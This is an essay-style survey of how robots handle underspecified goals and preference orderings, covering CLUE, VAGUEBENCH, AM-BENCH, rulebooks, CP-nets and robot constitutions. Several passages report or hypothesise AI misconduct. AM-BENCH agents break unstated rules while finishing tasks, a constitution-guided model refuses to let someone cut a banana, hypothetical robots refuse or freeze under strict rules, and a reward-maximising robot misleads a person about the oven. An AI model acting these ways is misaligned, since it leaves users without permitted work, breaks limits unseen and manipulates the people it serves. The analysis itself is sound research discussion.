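In STRIPS, the planner receives its goal as a formula and only has to find the actions. A robot that receives a short spoken request may also have to work out what would satisfy the request. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a system for such requests, and reports tests of it on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

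One of its tasks was to find the barrel with hazardous contents. The robot was not told where the barrels were or what would indicate a hazard, and tarpaulins covered some of them. CLUE gathers this information in a repeated cycle:

1. A language model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) writes a structured note. It contains the model's current understanding of the goal, the things the robot has confirmed, the possibilities it is considering or has ruled out, and what remains uncertain.
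2. The model picks a relevant idea, such as "barrel", and looks it up in a three-dimensional map that the robot builds from its camera as it moves. Each point in the map carries a list of numbers that a program can compare with words. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the model can try "bag".
3. The map returns likely places and the robot goes to look. A vision-language model answers a specific question about what the camera shows, for instance whether the barrel has dangerous contents. The robot can also pick things up and move them if they are in the way.
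4. The language model uses the answers to revise both its note and its plan. The cycle ends when the model reports an answer or the robot has used up its allowance of actions.

In the barrel task, the map showed three places where a barrel might be. The first had no barrel. The robot pulled the tarpaulins off the other two, read the signs underneath and found that one barrel held water and the other dangerous chemicals.

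Ravichandran and colleagues gave the robot fifteen tasks, of which nine were in a laboratory, three on a floor of an office building and three outdoors. Six tasks required the robot to identify a particular object, such as a bag of a certain brand. Six others described a purpose, such as carrying equipment for field experiments, preferably with a perch for a laptop. In the other three, something hid the object. The robot attempted each task once.

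CLUE succeeded in 13 of the 15 tasks. On the same robot, an alternative that received step-by-step instructions for each task succeeded in 14. Another alternative, NLMaps, had the same map and actions as CLUE, but it planned only once and did not check the map's answer. It succeeded in 3 tasks. It usually failed because the map had pointed to the wrong object and NLMaps had no way to detect the error.

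The gap between CLUE and the version with instructions is a single task, which is very weak evidence about which is more reliable. With fifteen attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate for CLUE of anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. The gap of ten tasks between CLUE and NLMaps is much harder to attribute to chance. It supports combining inspection with revising the plan, although the experiment did not separate their contributions.

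The comparison with step-by-step instructions also favours scripts more than everyday use would. Whoever wrote the steps already had to know which barrel was dangerous and how to get to it, and could have told the robot's user the answer. CLUE took longer, averaging about 223 seconds per task compared with 175, and needed nearly twice as many actions, but the times do not include the work of finding out what to put in the instructions.

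Another test suggests that looking around beforehand is not enough. For the nine laboratory tasks, the team used data from the robot's runs to build a map with DAAAM, a system that describes every object it detects without knowing what the task will be. A language model then tried to answer each request from the map alone. It succeeded in two tasks, while CLUE had succeeded in seven. The descriptions often lacked the detail the task required, and a program that only consults a map cannot act on the scene, for example by lifting a tarpaulin.

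One of CLUE's two failures was a poor grasp. The other was a misunderstanding. When asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box, but the right answer was a cart. So CLUE usually interpreted requests well, at least when the robot could find the answer in its surroundings. Besides success, the experiment measured the number of actions, the time taken and the use of the two models, but not what the robot disturbed along the way. Somebody had presumably covered the barrels for a reason, and a robot that uncovered them in the rain would have scored just as well.

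### What happens when instructions get shorter

CLUE used requests that left a lot open. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a detailed instruction, removes words that a person wouldn't miss, and measures how much worse the robot does. It contains 1,303 pairs of instructions for simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. In one pair, "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". It includes a pair only if three annotators independently agreed that the short version had the same purpose and was still clear in that room.

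The tests covered four vision-language models and two ways of organising an agent's work: having the model write a program, or having it alternate between reasoning and acting. When the instructions were short, success fell in all six cases, by 5.07 to 15.11 percentage points and by 7.97 on average. GPT-4o had the best results, but its success rate still dropped from 49.12 to 39.52 per cent. The agents also returned an empty plan more often with short instructions.

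The drop was larger when one of the same models controlled a real robot arm. The arm succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when told to put the two earphones "from red and blue cubes" on the table, but in only 10 per cent when the instruction left out the number of earphones and the cubes. This result comes from only ten trials with one pair of instructions. In a larger series of 270 trials with 27 pairs, the success rate fell from 77.78 to 45.93 per cent.

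These figures show that the systems relied on words that a human helper could do without, though some of the removed words do seem to matter. "Cook the tomato in the microwave" became "cook the tomato", which no longer rules out the hob, so some of the shortened instructions may have introduced a real choice despite the annotators' agreement. The models were also old by then, since OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the others were of a similar generation.

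Qu and colleagues argue that larger models won't fix the problem. They compared three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and found that the relative drop in success with short instructions grew from 4.2 per cent in the smallest to 34.7 per cent in the largest. But the smallest succeeded in only 1.9 per cent of tasks with the full instructions, so its success rate had little room to fall. The largest still did much better than the others with short instructions, succeeding in 28.4 per cent of tasks. Results from three sizes of one older model are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

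Changing the prompt helped more. The new prompt told the largest Qwen model to concentrate on the target object and its final state, ignore inessential context, and not assume any requirement that the instruction didn't mention. The relative drop shrank from 34.73 to 11.29 per cent, but success with full instructions fell from 43.51 to 39.98 per cent. This trade-off is reasonable for heating bread but worrying for the jigsaw, because nobody mentioned that the jigsaw should stay whole and the prompt tells the robot not to assume unmentioned requirements.

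Newer robots seem to manage short commands in unfamiliar homes, though not reliably. Figure's reported success rate for its humanoid does not separate misunderstood commands from physical failures such as dropped towels. The planning agents in *RobotAgentBench* produced sensible instructions but had trouble carrying them out, which suggests that understanding a short request had become less of an obstacle than acting on it. We cannot tell from either result how often a robot that finished the job also did something the household would have objected to.

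### Why every successful plan ties

A robot can achieve its goal and still do something objectionable, because a goal does not rank the outcomes that satisfy it. Doyle and colleagues point out that a goal therefore gives the robot no basis for choosing between two plans that are both certain to achieve it. It also doesn't help the robot choose between two plans that might fail, even if one is much more likely to work.

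The number of tied plans can be large even for one table. Suppose each of the five things on it has two operators like *slide* and *sweep*, one that the person would accept and one that she wouldn't, and that no operator interferes with another. The robot can deal with the five things in 5! = 120 orders and choose the operators in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so 120 × 32 = 3,840 plans satisfy the goal. The person would accept only the 120 that use the right operator every time, or one in 32.

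Most of this freedom is useful. The person doesn't care whether the plates or the medicine go first, and would find it tedious to specify an order. That choice is harmless, but the goal leaves the robot equally free to choose between a whole jigsaw and a box of pieces.

A planner still has to return one plan. It may return the first one it finds, as STRIPS did, or the one with the fewest steps. Choosing the shortest plan would have improved the light-switch plan, but it could lead to a worse plan for the table. If the tray were in the kitchen, the robot would need extra steps to fetch it, and the shortest plan would be to sweep the jigsaw into its box.

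Tests of software agents that work with files and command-line tools provide evidence that this problem can go unnoticed. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent ones, attempted every version three times in each of four programs for running agents, for a total of 20,160 runs.

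The researchers recorded separately whether an agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints in the complete version. In one task, for example, an agent had to set the permissions on a directory. If it consulted a forbidden source of credentials on the way, it failed on compliance even if the permissions were right in the end. The percentages for five of the seven versions were:

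| What was wrong with the instruction | Completed | Complied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On average, ambiguous or missing constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, completion rose slightly, and no run both completed the task and respected the rules. Users will notice when an agent without a goal fails to finish, as it usually does. But if only the constraints are missing, the agent finishes as often as before, and a user who looks only at the result has no reason to suspect that it broke the rules.

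The 4.7 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often agents behave acceptably in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that could break the rules and judged the agents by rules they hadn't been told. They also tested software, whereas a robot's camera may give it clues that a file system doesn't, such as a half-finished jigsaw. Tests of robots also need to measure the two things separately, because a test that checks only whether the table is clear would give the tray and the box the same score.

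The obvious remedy is to add the constraint to the goal, making it "jigsaw off table and jigsaw whole". The planner would then reject *sweep*, because it deletes a fact the goal requires. This saves the author a great deal of work, since one constraint covers every plan the robot might make. But, as with scripts, it works only for constraints that somebody thinks of and that the robot's planning operators represent correctly.

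The longer goal also gives no guidance when the robot can't achieve all of it. With the teapot on the tray, the robot can either clear the table and break up the jigsaw, or leave the jigsaw where it is. Neither outcome satisfies the goal, so they tie again as failures.

Doyle and colleagues prove that splitting the goal in two does not help either, if having a goal means that every state that satisfies it is at least as good as every state that does not. A clear table with a broken jigsaw satisfies "jigsaw off table" and a cluttered table with the whole jigsaw does not, so the clear table is at least as good. But the cluttered table satisfies "jigsaw whole" and the clear table does not, so the cluttered table is also at least as good. The two must therefore be equally good, even if the person prefers one of them. However many independent goals there are, this definition can rank outcomes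 only by whether they satisfy all, some or none of the goals.

They propose a weaker definition, under which having a goal means preferring states that satisfy it, all else being equal. A clear table is then better than a cluttered one if the jigsaw is in the same condition in both cases. This removes the forced tie between C and W but does not rank either above the other, because the rooms differ in more than one respect. To choose between them, the robot needs to know whether the person would rather have a clear table or a whole jigsaw.

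## Writing a preference ordering in advance

Somebody who would rather have a whole jigsaw than a clear table can tell the robot so before it starts. Suppose she ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the jigsaw whole on the tray, whole on the table, and in pieces in its box. If the tray is empty, the robot slides the jigsaw onto it. If a visitor has put a teapot on it, the robot leaves the jigsaw on the table, the best outcome still possible. The ranking settles two choices that the goal "jigsaw off table" left open.

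### What counts as an ordering

We can write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y". This relation is a *preorder* if it has two properties:

- It is reflexive: x ≿ x for every outcome x.
- It is transitive: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

A preorder is complete if, for every pair of outcomes x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x (or both). If both hold, the outcomes are equally good. If only x ≿ y holds, x is better, written x ≻ y. If neither holds, the ordering leaves the pair unranked.

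A *utility function* u gives each outcome a number, and it represents the ordering if x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). When there are finitely many outcomes, a preorder has such a function if and only if it is complete. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers can be compared. For a complete preorder, let u(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as. For the jigsaw, this gives 3, 2 and 1. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Otherwise, y ≻ x by completeness, and u(y) is larger because it includes every outcome counted in u(x), plus y itself.

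The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls a preference *ordinal* if only the order matters and *cardinal* if the sizes of the numbers matter too. The sizes matter when the robot has to weigh the risk of spilling a glass against making an extra trip.

In *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences*, Siler and Cox call a plan optimal if no other plan is preferred to it. If the preference ordering is incomplete, a robot may find several optimal plans that are not ranked against each other. Siler and Cox point out that a missing ranking between two plans may mean that the person has no preference, so the robot can pick either, or that the robot doesn't know her preference, so picking either may turn out badly.

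### Rule order and penalties

Many agent programs contain a preference ordering that nobody wrote down as one. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, explain that when several plans would serve a goal, belief-desire-intention agents usually choose by a fixed ranking, typically the order of the rules in the code. A programmer could write two rules for the jigsaw:

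1. If the tray is empty, slide the jigsaw onto it.
2. Otherwise, leave the jigsaw alone.

The robot can apply this ranking quickly, but the code doesn't record the reason for it. A family that would rather have its jigsaws boxed has to find somebody who can work out which rules to change. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues propose writing the preferences separately and having software turn them into an ordered program before the agent runs. In one of their examples, whether somebody wants to travel depends on whether the payment will be online. The agent chooses a travel plan before it gets to the payment, so the software has to work out which later steps each plan will certainly or possibly involve.

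PDDL3, a language for describing planning problems, has *soft goals*, which a plan may fail to meet with a penalty. The planner counts the violations, and the person writing the problem can give each kind a weight. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for each thing left on the table and 10 for breaking up a jigsaw. With the teapot on the tray, leaving the jigsaw adds 3 points and sweeping it into its box adds 10, so the robot leaves it. But if the jigsaw is in the way of everything else, leaving all five things adds 15 points, so the robot sweeps the jigsaw into its box.

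This may be what the person wants, but whoever chose the weights 3 and 10 decided that breaking up the jigsaw is worse than leaving three things on the table and better than leaving four. Whatever the weights, enough small violations will outweigh a large one.

### Rules that never give way

A *lexicographic ordering* rules out such exchanges. The robot compares plans by the top rule and turns to the next rule only if the plans tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. Siler and Cox note that a strict ranking of all the goals orders plans this way, so a plan that achieves the top goal beats any plan that misses it, however many lesser goals the other achieves.

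The familiar example of a preference ordering written in advance is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a pool, detects danger there and runs in circles around it. It stops only when a human walks into the danger and the first law overrides the other two. On a strict reading of the laws, the robot should have gone straight to the pool, because obedience outranks self-protection. It circles because the laws in the story vary in strength, more like penalties than a lexicographic ranking.

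Applying a preference ordering strictly also causes problems. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because it may not injure a human being. Cutting the patient is an injury, and so is letting her die, so both choices break the highest-ranked law. Amending the law to require minimising harm would let the robot operate, but the robot would then have to compare amounts of harm.

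A household rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot's first rule is to minimise the risk of breaking anything, and its second is to clear as much of the table as possible. If each plate it lifts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking, and standing still carries no risk, the robot will stand still. It would do so even if the chance were one in a billion and there were a hundred dirty plates. If the cat might knock a plate off the table, standing still would also carry a risk, and the robot might act. But the second rule would still almost never matter, because it applies only when plans carry exactly the same risk, and they hardly ever do.

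A large penalty for breakage is no substitute for such a rule. If clearing a plate earns 1 point and breaking it loses a million, the robot will still lift it when the risk is one in ten million, because the expected loss is 0.1 points. No utility function can represent the rule if the risk can be any number between 0 and 1. For each level of risk, a clear table must get a higher number than a cluttered one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different risks cannot overlap, because a lower risk always ranks higher. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. The economist Gérard Debreu published an example of this kind in 1954.

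The obvious repair is a threshold, such as treating any risk below 1 in 1,000 as zero. The robot can then lift plates again, but somebody has to choose the threshold and decide what it applies to. If it applies to each lift, a household that clears 20 plates a day could lose up to seven a year without a single lift breaking the rule. If it applies to the whole evening, 20 lifts at 1 in 10,000 add up to about 2 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, so the robot is not allowed to clear the table.

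A threshold on *differences* in risk causes another problem. Suppose the robot ignores differences of less than 0.1 percentage points and otherwise prefers the safer plan, and that it has three plans:

| Plan | Risk of breakage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.02% | 30 minutes |
| Ordinary | 0.10% | 20 minutes |
| Hasty | 0.18% | 10 minutes |

The ordinary plan beats the careful one because the ordinary plan is faster and the difference in risk is too small to count. The hasty plan beats the ordinary one for the same reason. But the careful plan beats the hasty one, because their risks differ by 0.16 points, which is enough to count. These comparisons form a circle, so they are not transitive and cannot serve as a preference ordering. The robot's choice would depend on which pair it compared first.

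### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

The engineers at nuTonomy, which developed self-driving cars, did not want to rank every rule against every other at the start. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the format they used. A *rule* is a function that gives each course of events a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might measure how long the car was over the limit. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a preorder of priority, which may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

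Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

In the rulebook, the rule against being blocked has the highest priority and the rule about length has the lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance are not ranked against each other. Path *a* is then the worst and *c* is better than *d*, but *b* is not ranked against *c* or *d*. Path *b* becomes the best if an engineer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and *c* becomes the best if the engineer ranks clearance higher.

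Censi and colleagues welcome such gaps because they leave engineers free to choose details later. Developers fill the gaps before the car is on the road, adding priorities until they have a total order for the planner. The format also requires numbers. A parameter sets how close to an obstacle is too close, and Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from local driving data. Engineers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in one experiment changing the weights changed the car's path.

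In another of their experiments, the ranking determined which vehicle the car would hit. The planner of a test car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were coming slowly towards it. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side with a harder impact but would not be at fault.

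In 2019 nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules and covered a limited range of driving. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. That is a manageable number, but road traffic has unusually many established rules, and nobody has written an equivalent set for household settings such as other people's dining tables.

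### How many questions the person must answer

Someone has to rank the possible outcomes. The five things on the table can each go in three places, which gives 243 outcomes and, if there are no ties, 243! (243 × 242 × … × 1) possible rankings. In the worst case, each yes-or-no comparison rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so the person must answer at least log₂(243!), or about 1,580, questions. At ten seconds each, this takes nearly four and a half hours. With a sixth thing, there are 729 outcomes, and the minimum rises to about 5,890 questions, or more than sixteen hours.

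Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, observes that even in the best case, eliciting a preference ordering takes at least as many questions as there are possible states. He proposes that people state general preferences with exceptions. For example, a robot should bring coffee, but tea if the coffee urn is empty and there would be a delay, and still coffee if it is also late at night. A fixed ordering can therefore account for context, as long as its author anticipated it.

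*Conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, represent such statements compactly. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) ask the person to name each feature's "parents", the other features of the outcome that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of its parents' values, assuming everything else stays the same.

Suppose the person needs the glass of water to take her medicine. If the medicine stays on the table, the glass should stay too, and otherwise it should go to the kitchen. The medicine is then the parent of the glass, and nothing else has a parent. She gives three rankings for the glass, one for each place the medicine might be, and one ranking for each of the other four things, which makes seven rankings of three places each. Sorting three places takes at most three comparisons, so she answers at most 21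 questions instead of about 1,580. A sixth thing that depends on nothing else adds at most three more.

This saving depends on an assumption of independence. Let X be one feature, such as the place of the plates, and Y all the others. X is *preferentially independent* of Y if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

x₁y₁ ≿ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≿ x₂y₂.

In other words, if she prefers the plates in the kitchen when the laptop is upstairs, she must also prefer them there when it is on the table. For a feature with parents, this only has to hold while the parents' values are fixed. The assumption seems safe for the plates, but it fails for the laptop if its screen shows when to take each tablet, so that the laptop and tablets belong together. The more such links there are, the less work the network saves. If her preference about the glass depended on all four other things,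 she would need 81 rankings for the glass alone.

A network can also commit the person to comparisons she never made. Suppose she prefers the medicine to stay, all else being equal. The network then ranks "medicine stays, glass goes" above "both go", because only the medicine's place differs. Boutilier and colleagues point out that, in general, violating a preference about a parent is worse than violating one about its child. But she may well think that tablets without water are worse than a tidy table. If so, her preference about the medicine also depends on the glass, and the network contains a loop. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one complete ranking fits any network without loops, whereas a network with loops can be inconsistent.

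Most CP-nets also leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. Separate preferences for a clear table and a whole jigsaw don't determine which matters more when the robot cannot achieve both. The "all else being equal" goals of Doyle and colleagues have the same limitation. Building a CP-net takes so few questions partly because users aren't asked about such trade-offs.

Finding the best outcome in a loop-free network is easy. The software starts with the features that have no parents and gives each feature its preferred value in turn. If circumstances fix some values, it fills in the rest the same way. Choosing between two given outcomes is harder, and a robot may have to do this when certain combinations are impossible. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that determining whether a CP-net ranks one outcome above another is NP-hard even without loops,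 which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

### Outcomes that differ in a way the ordering leaves out

The 243 outcomes record only whether each thing stays on the table, goes to the kitchen or goes elsewhere in the house. Suppose the tray and the jigsaw box both belong on a shelf in the living room. The robot could slide the jigsaw onto the tray and put the tray on the shelf, or sweep the jigsaw into its box and put the box on the shelf. Both outcomes are recorded as the jigsaw being elsewhere in the house, so they tie, and the robot has no reason to keep the jigsaw whole even after some 1,580 answers.

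An ordering can rank every description of an outcome and still miss differences between the outcomes themselves. Its author can add a feature for the state of the jigsaw and still have none for a guest's hearing aid. The robot might then carry the hearing aid off in a napkin and throw both away, and the ordering would rank this equal to handing it back. Boutilier's method for filling gaps has a similar effect because it assumes that people have no preferences beyond those they state. This saves them from listing everything they don't care about, but it also treats whatever they forgot as something they don't care about. Numerical reward functions can also leave things out, with further consequences that depend on how hard the robot pursues the reward.

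A broader feature, such as "damage to anything valuable", would cover the hearing aid. The robot would then have to judge what is valuable and what counts as damage. Until recently, robots could not apply such a general rule.

### Written constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such rules with vision-language models. They put a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a *constitution*, at the start of the model's prompt. One of their constitutions includes the line "I should respect the privacy and property of others", which would presumably protect a hearing aid. Constitutions are meant to settle in advance what a robot may do in situations that nobody has listed. Most divide instructions into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking the acceptable ones, so they are not preference orderings.

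The team generated many of its rules automatically. Software added a hazard, such as a chainsaw, to photographs from homes and offices, and a model wrote a rule to prevent harm in each scene. Other software merged the rules and amended them by repeatedly prompting a model for a case in which a rule would fail. To test a constitution, the team gave the model a situation and an instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. It then compared the answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. In an "adversary" version, the team told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution.

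They compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of the results, as percentages of agreement with people, were:

| Rules in the prompt | Characters | Normal | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
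| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The longest constitution in the table had the best average over the two versions, 84.3 per cent. In the normal version, though, it scored only about four points higher than no rules, and two lines did slightly better. The model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, so the comparison somewhat understates its performance. Long, specific rules helped mainly when the prompt had corrupted the model's judgement.

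Amendments did not always help. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

The effect of a fixed constitution depends on the model that interprets it. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people by about two points and raised GPT-4 Turbo's by about one and a half. These differences are small enough to be chance, but other mistakes clearly came from interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a robot needs common sense to apply one. *Statutory Construction and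 Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a parallel with law, where even people struggle to interpret written rules consistently.

These experiments used models from 2024, and later work has tested robots' judgement of danger more directly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. According to the summary of the results in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, the models understood risks better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, it tests whether a robot can recognise when to refuse a risky action or ask a human for help.

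In November 2026 the company released a newer model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports Google's claim that the software can recognise hazards and refuse dangerous instructions. It also describes earlier tests by Robocurve, in which researchers placed a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot to stab "the object that is not the bread". Robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of the tests, and in 88 per cent when the researchers blurred the camera images.

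### The case for fixing an ordering

These results also support fixing some limits in advance. A limit on how hard a gripper may squeeze works even if the robot can't tell a doll from a baguette, and if a separate controller enforces it, nobody can talk the robot into exceeding it. The adversary tests also support fixed rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" holds up well because a model can apply it without any notion of good and bad. However, their test favoured such rules, since the prompt that corrupted the model's judgement also told it to obey the constitution.

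A fixed ordering is as predictable as a script, and an engineer can look up which comparison decided a choice. Engineers can also extend an ordering without undoing earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference already in it: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank by a suitable formula such as a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. A company can therefore let its cars learn local habits near the bottom of the rulebook while the safety rules stay on top. Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom may change existing preferences.

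Fixed limits are also easier to verify. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* cites two industrial standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, which classify how reliable a safety function has to be, and says that AI models must close several gaps before they can meet such standards. For a function that operates continuously, the second of the four levels in IEC 61508 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A constitution that does not match people's judgments on about one question in eight is far from that level, although the two figures measure different things. Engineers can precisely specify a speed limit for a robot near people and test it to such a standard, but they still have to show that the robot can detect the people.

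Censi and colleagues think that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national or global regulations after public debate, not chosen by engineers. A regulator can approve a written ranking, and a court can check whether the manufacturer followed it. Responsibility is harder to assign for a priority that a robot learned from examples. *ARC* adds that a good benchmark score does not establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site, so somebody has to specify that separately.

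These arguments are strong for limits that the robot can measure, that its designers can foresee and that hardly vary between households. Examples include maximum force, speed near people, rooms the robot may not enter and a ban on opening the medicine box. A lexicographic rule also works well for such limits. Many plans keep the gripper below its maximum force, so they tie on the top rule and the lower rules can rank them, but a rule that minimises the risk of breakage hardly ever produces a tie. The force limit also needs a number, but safety engineers can choose and test a single value for all homes.

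Even with a good limit, a robot may have to choose between bad options. Stopping whenever somebody comes near is usually safe, but not if the robot is holding a pan of burning oil. In Censi and colleagues' format, no situation counts as impossible, because a car that cannot avoid a collision still needs to choose the least harmful one.

Limits like these rule out dangerous plans but allow many others. The robot can stay below its maximum force, keep its distance from everyone and never open the medicine box, and still sweep the jigsaw into its box. The arguments for fixed limits don't help a manufacturer decide whether this family would mind this.

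## Why people's preferences do not fit one fixed ordering

The manufacturer could ask the family about their preferences, but the robot would get a fixed preference ordering only if the family had one. This would be true even if everyone were willing to answer any number of questions and the robot could store a ranking of any size.

Much of economics assumes that people's preferences fit one fixed ordering, at least roughly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how AI researchers adopted this assumption. Many systems assume that a person's choices approximately maximise a utility function, and try to infer that function from the choices. In the most common model, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one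 of two options is worth 1 point more than the other and β is 1, the person picks it about 73 per cent of the time. The other 27 per cent are treated as random mistakes.

People sometimes depart from a single preference ordering by mistake and sometimes for a reason. Their preferences vary with the situation, do not cover every choice, depend on how the question is asked, change over time and differ between members of a household.

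### A glass that somebody is drinking from

A person wants glasses taken to the kitchen, but not while a guest is drinking from one. If each outcome specifies only where the glass is, the person ranks "glass in the kitchen" above "glass on the table" after dinner but below it during dinner, so no fixed ordering fits both situations.

The standard reply is that these descriptions leave out too much. The philosopher John Broome discussed this move in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Taking a glass that the guest has finished with and taking one that she is still using are different outcomes, and if we describe them fully, the conflict disappears:

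- If the guest has finished, the kitchen is better than the table.
- If the guest is drinking, the table is better than the kitchen.

These two comparisons involve four outcomes, which fit into one ordering. The same method works when a preference depends on which other options are available. Suppose the person wants cake when there are two slices left, but fruit when there is only one, because she doesn't like to take the last slice. The cake and the fruit are the same in both cases, so the ordering has to include "she takes the last slice" as a separate outcome.

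However, if any difference can make a new outcome, nothing people do could show that they lack an ordering. Somebody might prefer the jigsaw on the tray to the jigsaw on the table, the table to the box, and the box to the tray. A defender of orderings could remove this circle by claiming that putting the jigsaw on the tray is a different outcome when the alternative is the table than when it is the box. To avoid this problem, Broome counted two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last slice passes this test, but taking a slice on a Tuesday normally does not. Somebody must then judge which differences matter before anybody can write the ordering, and a robot that could make this judgement would already know most of what the ordering was meant to tell it.

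Nobody could write down the full ordering in any case, because nobody can list every feature of an open environment that might matter. A person may well have a sensible answer for every situation once she is in it, but she cannot give the robot all those answers beforehand.

Engineers can try to give the robot a separate ordering for each context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is reasonable for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They see a problem if one robot works in many contexts and maximises its total reward across them. Suppose its reward function gives up to 10 points for an evening of clearing tables and up to 4 for scrubbing ovens. The robot can then gain 6 points by getting the person to ask it to clear the table instead of scrubbing the oven, perhaps by telling her that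 the oven looks fine. Each ordering may be right for its own context, but adding up the scores gives the robot a reason to influence which context it is in.

### Options that a person cannot rank

A woman is setting up a robot to look after her elderly father at night. She can set it to go into his bedroom every hour to check on him, or to stay in the hall and listen for a call. The visits are safer, but staying out respects his privacy, and she cannot say which is better.

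Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* against the view that she finds the two settings equally good and the robot can therefore use either. Suppose the manufacturer offers quieter wheels, which make the visits slightly better.

1. She prefers quiet visits to ordinary visits.
2. If ordinary visits and staying out were equally good, quiet visits would have to be better than staying out.
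3. She still cannot say whether quiet visits are better than staying out.

So her preferences are incomplete. For her, neither ordinary visits nor staying out is better, and the two are not equally good either. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option.

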